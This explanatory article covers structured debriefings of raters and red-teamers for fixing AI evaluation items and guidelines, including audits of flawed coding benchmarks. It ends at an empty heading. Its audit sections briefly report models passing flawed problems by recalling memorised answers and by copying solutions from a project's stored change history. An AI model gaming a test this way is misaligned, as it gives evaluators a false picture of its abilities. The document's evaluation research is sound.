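# Improving evaluation items and rating guidelines through structured feedback from raters and red-teamers

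## What is a structured debriefing, and what kinds of flaw can it find?

Structured group debriefing is a method for finding faults in the tests and written instructions that people use to judge AI systems. Soon after a group has used the material, someone leads an item-by-item discussion of the problems they had. The people responsible for the material then use those reports to revise it. Survey researchers developed the method to fix questionnaires, and most research on it still concerns surveys.

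Here, *instrument* means an evaluation item, a red-teaming task, or a rating guideline. An evaluation item is a question or task in a test of an AI system, along with its answer key or scoring test. One example is "At what temperature does water boil?", with the key "100". In a red-teaming task, a person tries to make an AI system behave badly to find its weaknesses. The task might be "Get the assistant to explain how to pick a lock, in ten messages or fewer." A rating guideline is a written instruction for judging or labeling an output, such as "Mark a response as harmful if it could help someone injure another person."

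All three examples leave something out. A system that answers "212 degrees Fahrenheit" is right but fails an exact match with the key. Someone attempting the lock task cannot tell whether a general explanation of how locks work counts as success. A rater judging a response about sharpening kitchen knives has to decide alone how broadly to interpret "could help".

Raters, whom many papers call annotators, judge or label outputs by a guideline, and red-teamers carry out the attacks. Designers write the evaluation items and guidelines or decide how to change them. The discussion leader runs the debriefing. Raters and red-teamers usually encounter flaws first, but designers do not always ask them about these flaws. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied 52 people who hire data workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. It argues that the workers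 who collect and label data know it most intimately but are often left out of the critical discussions about it.

### From survey interviews to AI ratings

*Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004) dates trial runs of questionnaires, called pretests, to around the beginning of the modern sample survey in the mid-1930s. In a conventional pretest, interviewers train as they would for the real survey and conduct a handful of interviews each. They then meet to describe their experiences and say what they think is wrong with the questions.

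Interviewers are useful to debrief because they are present when a respondent hesitates, asks what a word means or gives an answer that fits none of the boxes, whereas the designer may see only the tallies. Esposito, Campanelli and colleagues, in *Determining Which Questions Are Best*, describe interviewers as being in a "unique position" to judge questions, partly because experienced ones can predict which will fail. In their trial of new questions for the Current Population Survey, the US government's labour-force survey, interviewers objected to a question about "work for pay or other types of compensation". Some respondents did not know what the last phrase covered, and some found "compensation" too intellectual a word.

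The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Approaches to Developing Questionnaires* (1983), a handbook for US federal agencies, describes two ways of collecting this knowledge. Interviewers can talk, usually in a group, or each can fill in a written evaluation form. Group discussion was the most common choice by 1989, when Cannell, Oksenberg and colleagues complained in *New Techniques for Pretesting Survey Questions* that it often yielded little more than verdicts that a question "worked" or "didn't work". In a structured debriefing, the leader addresses this problem by working from a prepared outline and pressing interviewers to identify the particular item, the particular words and what went wrong with them. The findings are still qualitative, so a session can show that a problem exists but not how many people it affects. It can also reveal problems that no designer foresaw and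 so could not have listed on a form.

The handbook opens with a seemingly simple question, "How many cars do you own?" "Car" may or may not include vans, campers, motorcycles, tractors and snowmobiles. "You" may mean the respondent or the whole household. "Own" may or may not cover a vehicle that is leased or still being paid for. Even two readings of each word would give eight versions of the question. A woman who owns a camper van outright and whose husband leases a saloon car can truthfully answer zero, one or two, depending on how she reads the question, without ever feeling confused.

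A survey interviewer reads a question aloud and watches someone else struggle with it. In AI evaluation, a rater reads the guideline and also has to act on it, so the rater resembles the respondent as much as the interviewer. Esposito and colleagues worried that interviewers who reported respondents' trouble with "compensation" were really reporting their own, but a guideline's designer needs to hear about the rater's own trouble. However, a rater can also misread an instruction without noticing, as the camper-van owner does, and so have no trouble to report.

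Research on AI data also supports holding the session after the work. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend labelling data in batches and checking after each one, because raters get to know a task, and problems emerge, only once the work is under way. Exchange between the two fields continues, for example in a conference course that Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) taught on what survey research can offer people who build AI training data.

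### Five sources of bad labels

A report that "item 14 was a mess" is of little use until someone works out what was wrong with the item. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of trouble, because problems that look alike in the finished labels need different repairs. The paper draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Because the interview sample is small and includes only people in research roles, the scheme is better read as a set of distinctions than as evidence of which problems are most common. The table gives the paper's definitions and remedies. Its examples are illustrations based on one imagined guideline, "Choose the more helpful of the two responses."

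| Source | What is wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | A tired rater picks the first response every time | Retrain raters, give them feedback, or remove them |
| Ambiguity | The instructions contain too little information to settle the label | One response is thorough and the other brief, and the guideline has no rule on length | Improve the instructions or refine the set of labels |
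| Impossibility | The data contain too little information to settle the label | The user asks about an attached file that raters cannot see | Process the data again, or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the rater's values, beliefs or tastes | Both responses are competent poems | Improve the instructions or refine the set of labels |
| Identity | The rater does not belong to the population whose judgment the designer wants | A chatbot supplies the labels for a study of human preferences | Remove raters from outside that population |

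Raters do sometimes make plain errors. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, the first two batches of labels showed agreement of 0.746 and 0.710, where the researchers had expected about 0.80. They found that several prolific workers had labelled at random or by a fixed pattern without reading the posts. They compared each worker with the majority of the other seven on the same post, removed those who matched it less than a quarter of the time, and had the posts labelled again. This was the right fix, because rewording doesn't help if workers don't read. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees, however, talked more about honest mistakes, which they attributed to fatigue or to shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment from its keywords.

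Items that are impossible to rate are easy to miss, because a rater who has no way to decline will guess, and the guess looks like any other label. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a dataset whose raters could mark a text as very unclear instead of naming an emotion. They did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows, or 1.6%. This mark is different from a blank or a judgment that the text expresses no emotion.

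Ambiguity is harder to distinguish from subjectivity, and AI ratings often involve both. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several raters compared the same pairs of AI responses. Raters diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one pair, one answer about gold and silver necklaces ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Underspecified prompts played a part in 20% and 22%. For example, a user told the system to pretend to be a database server, and the two responses interpreted the request in different but reasonable ways. Taste played a part in 14% and 22%, as with a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". The researchers conclude that most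 of the disagreement came from individual preference rather than raters' mistakes. Sorting the pairs required judgment too, and the three researchers who did it agreed with one another only moderately.

Whether a disagreement over length comes from ambiguity or subjectivity depends on what the designer intended. If the designer wanted raters to favor brevity but never wrote that down, the guideline is ambiguous, and adding a sentence fixes it. If the designer wanted to learn what people like, the disagreement is a finding. Harvey and colleagues list the same remedies for both sources, which is a little too simple, because a rule that settles a matter of taste raises agreement by changing what the labels measure. Raters can't determine on their own which case applies, which is one good reason to have a designer present when they describe their difficulty.

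*Beyond Consensus* (2026) instead groups the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. It stresses that these interact, so an ambiguous sentence may divide raters by social identity. It treats ambiguity as a property of the data, whereas Harvey and colleagues use the word only for the instructions. Anyone who records debriefing reports has to choose one usage and keep to it, and limiting the word to instructions has the advantage of showing which document needs editing.

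### Why removing raters does not repair a guideline

Suppose a designer wants the shorter of two correct answers to win but leaves this out of the guideline. Six of ten raters prefer the longer answer and four prefer the shorter. A manager assumes the minority are careless and replaces them, though they had guessed the designer's intent correctly. The new raters read the same guideline and, if they resemble the first ten, two or three of them will also choose the longer answer. After a few rounds of replacement, all the raters prefer the longer answer, so they agree with each other but every label is the reverse of what the designer wanted.

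Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to ambiguous instructions or impossible items. For *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one of the researchers worked for nine weeks in a Chinese data annotation centre. Clients there typically demanded overall accuracy above 95%, and the enforcement included pay deductions, suspensions and unpaid retraining, which the researchers judged often unnecessary and counterproductive. Raters who face such penalties also learn to keep quiet about instructions they do not understand.

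In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) compared how clearer instructions and bonus pay affect raters' accuracy. They randomly assigned 307 people to label images under clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards. (A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule; a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard.) Within each group, some people received only the base pay of £4.50, while others could earn a further £3 for accuracy. Raters with clear rules were 14% more accurate than raters with vague standards, while the bonus added 3%. People working under rules also reported trouble with 22% fewer images. However, raters with both rules and a bonus took 32% longer per image than those with neither. It is easier to write rules for labelling images against a known answer than for judging whether an AI response is helpful, so the effect may differ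 in size for AI responses, though it would probably be in the same direction.

Patterns in the labels can help a designer identify some of the sources. Careless mistakes tend to scatter, while a gap in the instructions produces the same mistake repeatedly. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) accordingly treats systematic misinterpretations as a sign that parts of its guidelines were still ambiguous. Harvey and colleagues recommend a "cannot judge" option to separate impossibility from ambiguity, and having the same rater label an item twice, some time apart, to separate ambiguity from subjectivity. Repeat labeling is rarely reported, appearing in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. It is also a weak test, since a rater who has settled on a private reading of an ambiguous rule will repeat a label as consistently as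 one with a firm opinion. Telling these two raters apart requires asking them why they chose the label, which a debriefing gives someone the chance to do.

### Agreement and validity

Designers usually hear of trouble through a number. Agreement is how often raters give the same item the same label, and the raw percentage is flattering when one label dominates, because two people who mark nearly everything "safe" will coincide often without judging anything alike. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews, corrects for this:

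κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items on which the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters systematically disagree.

Suppose two raters label the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe, and each uses "unsafe" ten times. They both choose "safe" for 84 responses and "unsafe" for 4, and they split on the other 12, so observed agreement is 0.88. By chance, both would choose "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and "unsafe" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Kappa better reflects how well the raters identify unsafe responses together, because they agreed on only 4 of the 16 that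 at least one of them called unsafe. Kappa can be similarly low for real preference ratings. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

An instrument is valid if it measures what its designer intends, and raters can agree perfectly even when it doesn't. Suppose a guideline reads "Mark the response as correct if it answers the question." The designer means that the answer must be true, but both raters think it only has to address the question. Of 100 responses, 40 are true, 30 are on topic but false, and 30 are off topic. Both raters mark the same 70 as correct. Observed agreement is 1 and chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is 0.42 / 0.42 = 1, the highest possible value. Yet the AI system scores 70% when it should score 40%.

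Klie and colleagues make the standard point that agreement helps to estimate reliability, which is necessary but not sufficient for validity. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity or real differences in interpretation rather than poor work.

A shared misreading is also the flaw a debriefing is most likely to miss. Raters report where they had trouble, and these two raters had none. In an example from Cannell and colleagues, some survey respondents take the word "doctor" to include chiropractors and osteopaths, while others take it to mean only physicians. Both groups answer without hesitation, so the interviewer doesn't notice the difference. Presser and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of the conventional pretest, and add that no scientific evidence supports the common belief that such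 pretests catch a questionnaire's major problems.

Cannell and colleagues expected the best remedy to be asking respondents directly what they took a term to mean. A discussion leader can do the same with raters. The two raters above would say no if the leader only asked whether the guideline gave them any trouble. But if the leader asked them to name a response they had marked as correct and explain why, one of them would eventually pick a false one, and a designer who was listening would notice the mistake immediately.

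## Why do flawed items survive expert review?

Designers can also have experts check each item for flaws before anyone uses the instrument. OpenAI has done this several times with one family of coding tests, and later audits showed how much the experts had missed.

The family began in 2023 with SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a real bug report or feature request on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. An AI system gets the text of the request and the project's code from before anyone dealt with it, and has to change the code. The programmer who originally handled the request submitted a pull request, a package of code changes, and included tests to check them. SWE-bench uses those tests to grade the AI system automatically, without showing them to it. The system solves the problem only if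 its code passes all of them, along with older tests that check that nothing else has broken.

The tests therefore serve as the answer key for the request. Their writer had already solved the problem in one particular way and wrote the tests to check that solution.

### Three reviewers for every problem

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the request was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. They could also describe any other major fault. OpenAI treated a rating of 2 or 3 as severe and used the highest of the three ratings, so one severe rating was enough to remove a problem.

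One of the flawed problems came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The report didn't mention a warning, but the test required the repaired function to warn that the setting was obsolete. The warning had to use wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not read.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for underspecified requests and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total and drew the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 that remained. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. A larger share of easy problems could explain some of the rise, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

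Outsiders had good reason to trust the result. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, and gave the three independent reviews as their main reason for confidence. They also examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. For the upper figure of 10%, they assumed that problems solved by only one or two of the systems were flawed at the same rate.

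### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem that an engineer flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

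Overly strict tests, which reject working solutions because of details that don't matter, accounted for 35.5% of the audited problems. In one example, a user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, asked for its diagrams to show the type of each variable, as in `a : String`. The programmer who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function of that name, which the request never mentions. A system that draws the diagrams correctly still fails if it lacks a function of that name, because the test file won't load.

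Another 18.8% had tests that checked unstated requirements. The example comes from sympy, a mathematics library, whose function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function missed the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The AI system sees only this report, but the pull request that fixed the bug also addressed two other reports about the function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the report they saw but failed the tests for the other two.

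The remaining 5.1% had assorted faults. In total, 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) were flawed: 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had unstated requirements and 7 had other faults. Those 82 are 16.4% of all 500 problems in the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, which would give 297 flawed problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 after a model kept failing them. Flawed tests make models fail, so flaws were bound to be more common among those problems than elsewhere.

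The 16.4% figure is a minimum, because the engineers did not re-examine the other 362 problems. They also chose problems that models had failed, which is a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since models pass those. Even this minimum is well above Brand and Denain's upper figure.

If all 82 problems were unsolvable, no system could score above 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the best score of 80.9% would already have been close to that limit. But some models solved flawed problems by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the request did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework the problem came from, had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. A flawed item like this lowers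 the scores of models that haven't seen the answer and so raises the relative standing of those that have. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The designers of the newer benchmark knew about these flaws and tried to prevent them. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems, 731 of them public, and states that people verified every one. Writers expanded each request into a fuller problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where it mattered, they also named the functions and classes that the tests expected, which would have fixed the pylint problem. Reviewers then dropped any test that was irrelevant to the request or too broad, which should have fixed the sympy problem.

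Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's recommendation lasted five months. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public problems. The best pass rate on those problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 problems as possibly broken. Two reviews of those problems then ran in parallel.

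In one review, AI agents investigated each problem several times. They could open the project's code, run the tests and see how earlier attempts had failed, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision.

In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each problem after training on the benchmark's goals, a list of flaw types and some borderline cases. Each engineer formed a judgment from the problem statement, the tests and the original solution before looking at the automated analysis or the record of a model's attempt. This order makes the engineers less likely to anchor on the machine's output. They then chose a label and a severity rating, backed by concrete evidence, and escalated disagreements and doubtful cases for further review.

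| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged problems | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 problems | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all 731 with low-coverage tests as the main flaw | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The reviewers found overly strict tests, unstated requirements, low-coverage tests that let incomplete solutions pass, and misleading prompts that point a model towards the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two, so a system that followed the instructions would fail.

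OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public problems are broken, a figure between the two reviews' results. Both reviews covered only the flagged problems, so any flaws the filter missed among the other 445 would raise the total. But the reviewers may have been more likely to find fault with a problem because they knew the filter had flagged it. Outsiders cannot settle this because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual problems. In 2024, by contrast, it released all of its reviewers' labels.

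The rates of 16% for the first benchmark and 30% for the second are not directly comparable, because OpenAI audited the two differently. The earlier audit started from one model's failures, whereas the later one screened every public problem and also counted tests that were too easy to pass. Still, many flawed items got through even though Deng and colleagues had added human checks aimed at these faults.

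Some weaknesses are also hard to see by reading an item. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after finding that some models were copying the correct solution from the project's stored history of changes. A reviewer could approve the request and every test without noticing that this history contained the solution.

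### People and AI agents as finders of flaws

In the two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases for the flaw types that the agents reported. The engineers called more problems broken and more often gave one problem several labels. OpenAI concludes that the agent-assisted review was conservative because it found the same broad types of flaw but undercounted problems that had several flaws.

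The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main flaw in about 69 problems and the agents in about 30. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The agents may have relied on failed attempts as clues, and a lenient test produces few of them. To find a lenient test, a reviewer has to think of a bad solution that nobody has tried and see that it would pass.

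The comparison does not cleanly separate people from machines, because a researcher made the final decisions in the agent-assisted review and the engineers could consult the automated analysis once they had formed a view. There was also no independent list of true flaws, so the engineers' higher count could mean that they were better at finding flaws or that they had a lower threshold for what counts as one. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged problem. This seems inconsistent with the 37 flagged problems they left out of their 249, unless "flagged" here refers to the 200 that the agent-assisted review had judged broken.

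In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models against a list of faults that was closer to independent. Experts had re-reviewed 50 bioinformatics problems from the BIXBench benchmark and revised 17 of them, fixing 24 faults. When given the original versions, the best single model identified 13 of the 24 faults, and the five together identified 20. The exercise cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

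The models also produced a lot of noise. They reported 383 findings across the 50 problems, including duplicates, and 272 did not match any of the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues sorted through these in just under an hour and considered 24 of them strong. Those 24 fell into five distinct clusters of faults. A person still has to check the findings from this kind of AI review, but that takes much less time than reviewing every problem from scratch.

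Experts and models missed different flaws. All five models failed to pinpoint an ambiguity in the term "frequency ratio" that the experts had caught. But all five found that one reference solution dropped two samples from the data, which the instructions didn't mention and the experts had missed. In another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, the creators and nine subject experts had checked the problems over several rounds, yet Tu and colleagues' models still found 12 faults that the creators later confirmed. In one case, the instructions named a data file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution used a different file recorded at 100 hertz. In another, the instructions asked for drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the scoring program searched for the ordinary name "Foscarnet".

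Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an AI auditor on 168 benchmarks. Without access to OpenAI's findings, it flagged both the pylint and the sympy problems as seriously flawed. When the auditor could read records of models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, people checked 25 of its serious findings and fully confirmed 23. When it read only the problems, at an average cost of 42 cents each, it marked 21 of the 500 as seriously flawed and 36 more as having minor flaws, whereas OpenAI's engineers had found at least 82 flawed problems.

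Coding benchmarks did better than most in this audit. The auditor reported serious flaws in 14.1% of coding problems, compared with 42.2% of problems in AI safety and alignment benchmarks. These rates are rough, because people who checked a sample of serious findings from 12 benchmarks fully agreed with only 73% of them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable auditors would differ over borderline cases. Even so, the rates give designers of safety tests no reason to think that flawed items are mainly a problem in coding benchmarks.

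### Why the first review missed so much

OpenAI has only partly explained why flawed items survive review. In 2024 it warned that reviewers can easily overlook a fault, and said that its reviewers were not necessarily experts in the projects concerned, although they had time to study them. In 2026 it added that catching the flaws took "multiple extensive human labeling campaigns". It also attributed the flaws to how the source material is written. Programmers write requests and tests for colleagues who can ask each other questions, and they write tests to check one particular change. This explains why flaws are common in such problems, but OpenAI has not explained how the 82 flawed problems each got past three reviewers, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

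One reason is that there were so many flaws to catch. The 2024 reviewers removed about 1,160 problems and missed at least 82 flawed ones. If every removal was justified, they missed at least 6.6% of the flawed problems. Three reviewers working independently would miss about that share if each overlooked 40% of the flaws (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). OpenAI thought the filtering was probably too strict. If only half of the removals were justified, the reviewers missed at least 12.4%, and each would have overlooked about half of the flaws (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125).

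The calculation overstates the benefit of adding reviewers because it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to see. If three reviewers miss a subtle flaw, a fourth is likely to miss it for the same reason.

Reviewers may have noticed some of the 82 flaws. A reviewer who saw a gap in a request but rated it 1 would have left the problem in the set. The labels from 2024 are public, so if OpenAI released the list of the 82, it would be easy to count how many had such ratings. Ganhotra complains that neither of the company's reversals came with an audit trail of this kind.

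A more important difference is probably that later reviewers had better evidence. In 2024 a failed attempt revealed little about a problem, because the best systems failed most problems. By 2026 a strong model's repeated failure was a sign that the item might be flawed. The details of a failure also help. Someone reading the pylint tests has to notice one unfamiliar name in a line of imports and then check that the request doesn't mention it. The error message from a failed attempt shows directly that `get_annotation` is missing.

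Wang and colleagues measured how much records of models' attempts help an AI auditor find flawed problems. On eight benchmarks, access to these records led the auditor to report serious flaws in a further 8.5% of problems on average. When it read the problems alone, it found only about half of the serious flaws that it found with the records. The model had passed many of the flagged problems, so the auditor was not flagging problems only because a model had failed them. Tu and colleagues found a similar benefit from models' attempts on ScienceAgentBench, but their results on BIXBench were mixed.

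The same reasoning applies to raters and red-teamers, who have attempted the task, whereas an expert reviewer may only have read it. But much of the evidence from their attempts is in their memory, so someone has to ask them for it before they forget it.

Knowing the answer can also hide a flaw. Tu and colleagues suggest that designers become fixed on their own solution and assume that others would make the same choices. Psychologists call the second tendency the curse of knowledge. Whoever dropped the two samples from the bioinformatics data probably had a sound reason and forgot that nobody else knew it. Tu and colleagues did not test this interpretation, and it fits the people who wrote the items better than it fits outside reviewers. But a reviewer with the original solution open is in a similar position, because the function name `get_annotation` seems obvious to anyone who has already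 seen it.

Wang and colleagues tell their auditor to imagine giving five competent developers the request without the tests, and to ask whether most would pass. A designer could do this with real people and then ask them what they had to guess. OpenAI describes no step in which its reviewers tried to solve a problem before seeing the key.

In 2024 and in both later audits, engineers judged the problems separately. OpenAI then combined their ratings by a rule or sent disputed cases on for further review, and it has not said whether the reviewers ever talked to one another. The audits show that designers need better feedback than individual ratings, but they can't show that a debriefing would provide it. A reviewer who spotted the unmentioned function name in one pylint problem could have told colleagues to look for the same flaw in others, whereas a rating of 3 removed that one problem without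 alerting anyone else to the flaw. But under the 2024 rule a single severe rating was enough to discard an item, and in a discussion two confident colleagues might have talked the reviewer out of giving it.

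## How is a debriefing session run, and who should lead it?

The 1983 federal handbook sets out a procedure for debriefing survey interviewers, and most of it works for raters with small changes. The organisers fix a date, a group and an agenda, choose a leader and a note-taker, and write up the results quickly enough for a designer to use them. Choosing the leader is the hardest step, because raters may be least willing to criticise an instrument in front of the people who know it best.

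### Timing and numbers

The session should take place soon after the work, before memories fade. In its 1993 protocol for testing questionnaires, the US Census Bureau gives a few days as the usual gap. During a trial, a team can meet once at the end or repeatedly, even daily. Repeated meetings let the designer change a question in the evening and try the new wording the next day, so one trial can cover several versions.

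*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), which draws on a workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers at Bloomberg, suggests debriefing raters, individually or as a group, after they have finished a certain number of items. It recommends this mainly for projects where managers can't answer questions as they come up. For example, when several people label the same items so that the designer can compare their labels, answering one rater's question midway would spoil the comparison. A debriefing also spoils the comparison for anything the raters label afterwards, so the designer should calculate agreement before the meeting and keep later labels separate.

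*The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a French project on citizen consultations, held a meeting with four of its five raters a third of the way through the work. They discussed the difficulties so far and some texts that two raters had labelled very differently. Meeting earlier wastes less work, because a new rule can make every previous label obsolete. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) therefore places the discussion in a pilot stage whose labels nobody plans to use. The raters label court decisions independently, discuss the results and propose revisions, and the team adjusts the guideline until disagreement falls to an acceptable level. However, raters see few of the rare, awkward cases in a small pilot. A team that has time for two sessions should hold one after the pilot and another after the first real batch.

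A typical session lasts two or three hours, depending on the amount of material, though all-day sessions are not unusual. Anything longer than a couple of hours needs breaks. Raters who are paid by the item earn nothing from rating during a session, so the organisers should pay them for their time.

The handbook recommends splitting any group of more than 15 so that everyone can take part. Smaller groups get more from each person. In a two-hour session, 15 people have at most eight minutes each, while six have up to 20. In *Overview of Focus Groups*, Krueger (2015) says a group discussion typically has five to eight people. He warns that in groups of more than a dozen, people who can't find a pause in the conversation start whispering to their neighbours.

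The Census Bureau recommends inviting interviewers with different levels of experience and skill, since newcomers may have different concerns from veterans. Krueger recommends choosing participants who have something relevant in common, because people disclose more to people like themselves. A group of new and experienced raters who all do the same job at the same rank satisfies both recommendations. Their team leads can meet separately.

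A national survey may need sessions in several cities, partly because respondents in different regions have trouble with different questions or for different reasons. Several sessions also guard against the peculiarities of any one group, such as its interviewers' skills, its supervisor's instructions or its leader's ability to keep order. AI companies can divide sessions by office, language or contractor for the same reasons. If raters in only one of two offices struggle with a rule, the other office's supervisor may have been explaining it in a way the designer never approved. Krueger wants at least three groups so that the researcher can compare them.

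If there are hundreds of raters, even several sessions will reach only a fraction of them. The Census Bureau describes a two-stage solution in which a few groups identify the problem questions and the organisers then send everyone a questionnaire about those questions. In *The Use of Interviewer Debriefings to Identify Problematic Questions on Alternate Questionnaires*, Esposito and Hess also propose combining group discussion with a structured questionnaire, in response to criticism of debriefing as a way to test questions.

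### The agenda

The leader's outline covers the topics the designers most want feedback on. These usually include words that people may have misunderstood, questions they could not answer and questions they found sensitive. If the trial compared two versions of an instrument, the outline should also cover which worked better and why.

Participants receive the outline before the session, or at least at the start of it, so that they have time to recall relevant cases. They can also see where their main complaint will be discussed, which makes them less likely to raise it during another topic. Raters also need the responses they labelled, because someone who has labelled 400 is unlikely to remember a particular one without seeing it again.

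Krueger recommends starting with general questions and then moving to specific ones. The early questions get people talking and thinking about the subject, and the later ones usually produce the most useful answers. A leader who starts with the designer's list of suspect phrases may never hear about a problem the designer hadn't thought of.

Many teams also ask each participant to fill in a written evaluation form before the session. The Census Bureau explains that the organisers then have to decide who keeps the forms. Participants who bring their forms to the session can use them to remember everything they need to cover, whereas collecting the forms first gives the organisers a more independent count of how many people had each problem. Even then, the count isn't fully independent, because filling in the form may draw a person's attention to a problem that they later raise in the discussion.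 Teams can get both benefits if raters submit the form electronically the day before and the leader hands back copies halfway through the session.

### Leading the discussion

The leader begins by stressing that both praise and criticism are useful, then usually takes the group through the instrument item by item. Participants will spend some of the time on complaints that no designer can fix, such as slow software or low pay. The handbook advises leaders to expect this and let people vent.

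The World Health Organization's *Facilitators' manual for Debrief AAR* (2019) covers a similar meeting, the after-action review that health workers hold after an outbreak or other emergency. It advises leaders to keep the discussion on what happened and why, rather than who did it, and to ask "why" up to five times. In its example, laboratory results arrived late, apparently because samples were slow to reach the laboratory, and further questions revealed that the delivery vehicles had no fuel. A leader could use the same technique with raters who often leave a compulsory explanation blank or type a single letter. They may first say that the box slows them down, and then that the contractor pays them by the item. In that case, rewriting the instruction about explanations would achieve little.

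To find misreadings that raters haven't noticed, the leader can have them label the same few AI responses and then ask why their labels differ. This adapts an exercise from the World Bank's *Conducting the training*, a guide to teaching survey interviewers, in which trainers ask people to classify realistic cases, such as whether someone in a common local job is self-employed.

Leaders must also control their own reactions. Innovations for Poverty Action's guide *Conducting Focus Groups* warns that a nod or a "You are right" can influence what people say next. A leader who doesn't know a term should ask the speaker what it means rather than guess. Krueger adds that the leader should not press the group to reach a consensus. If participants read a sentence in a guideline in two incompatible ways, their disagreement is useful evidence that the sentence is unclear, and a leader who persuades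 them to settle on one reading hides that evidence.

### Notes, recordings and the written summary

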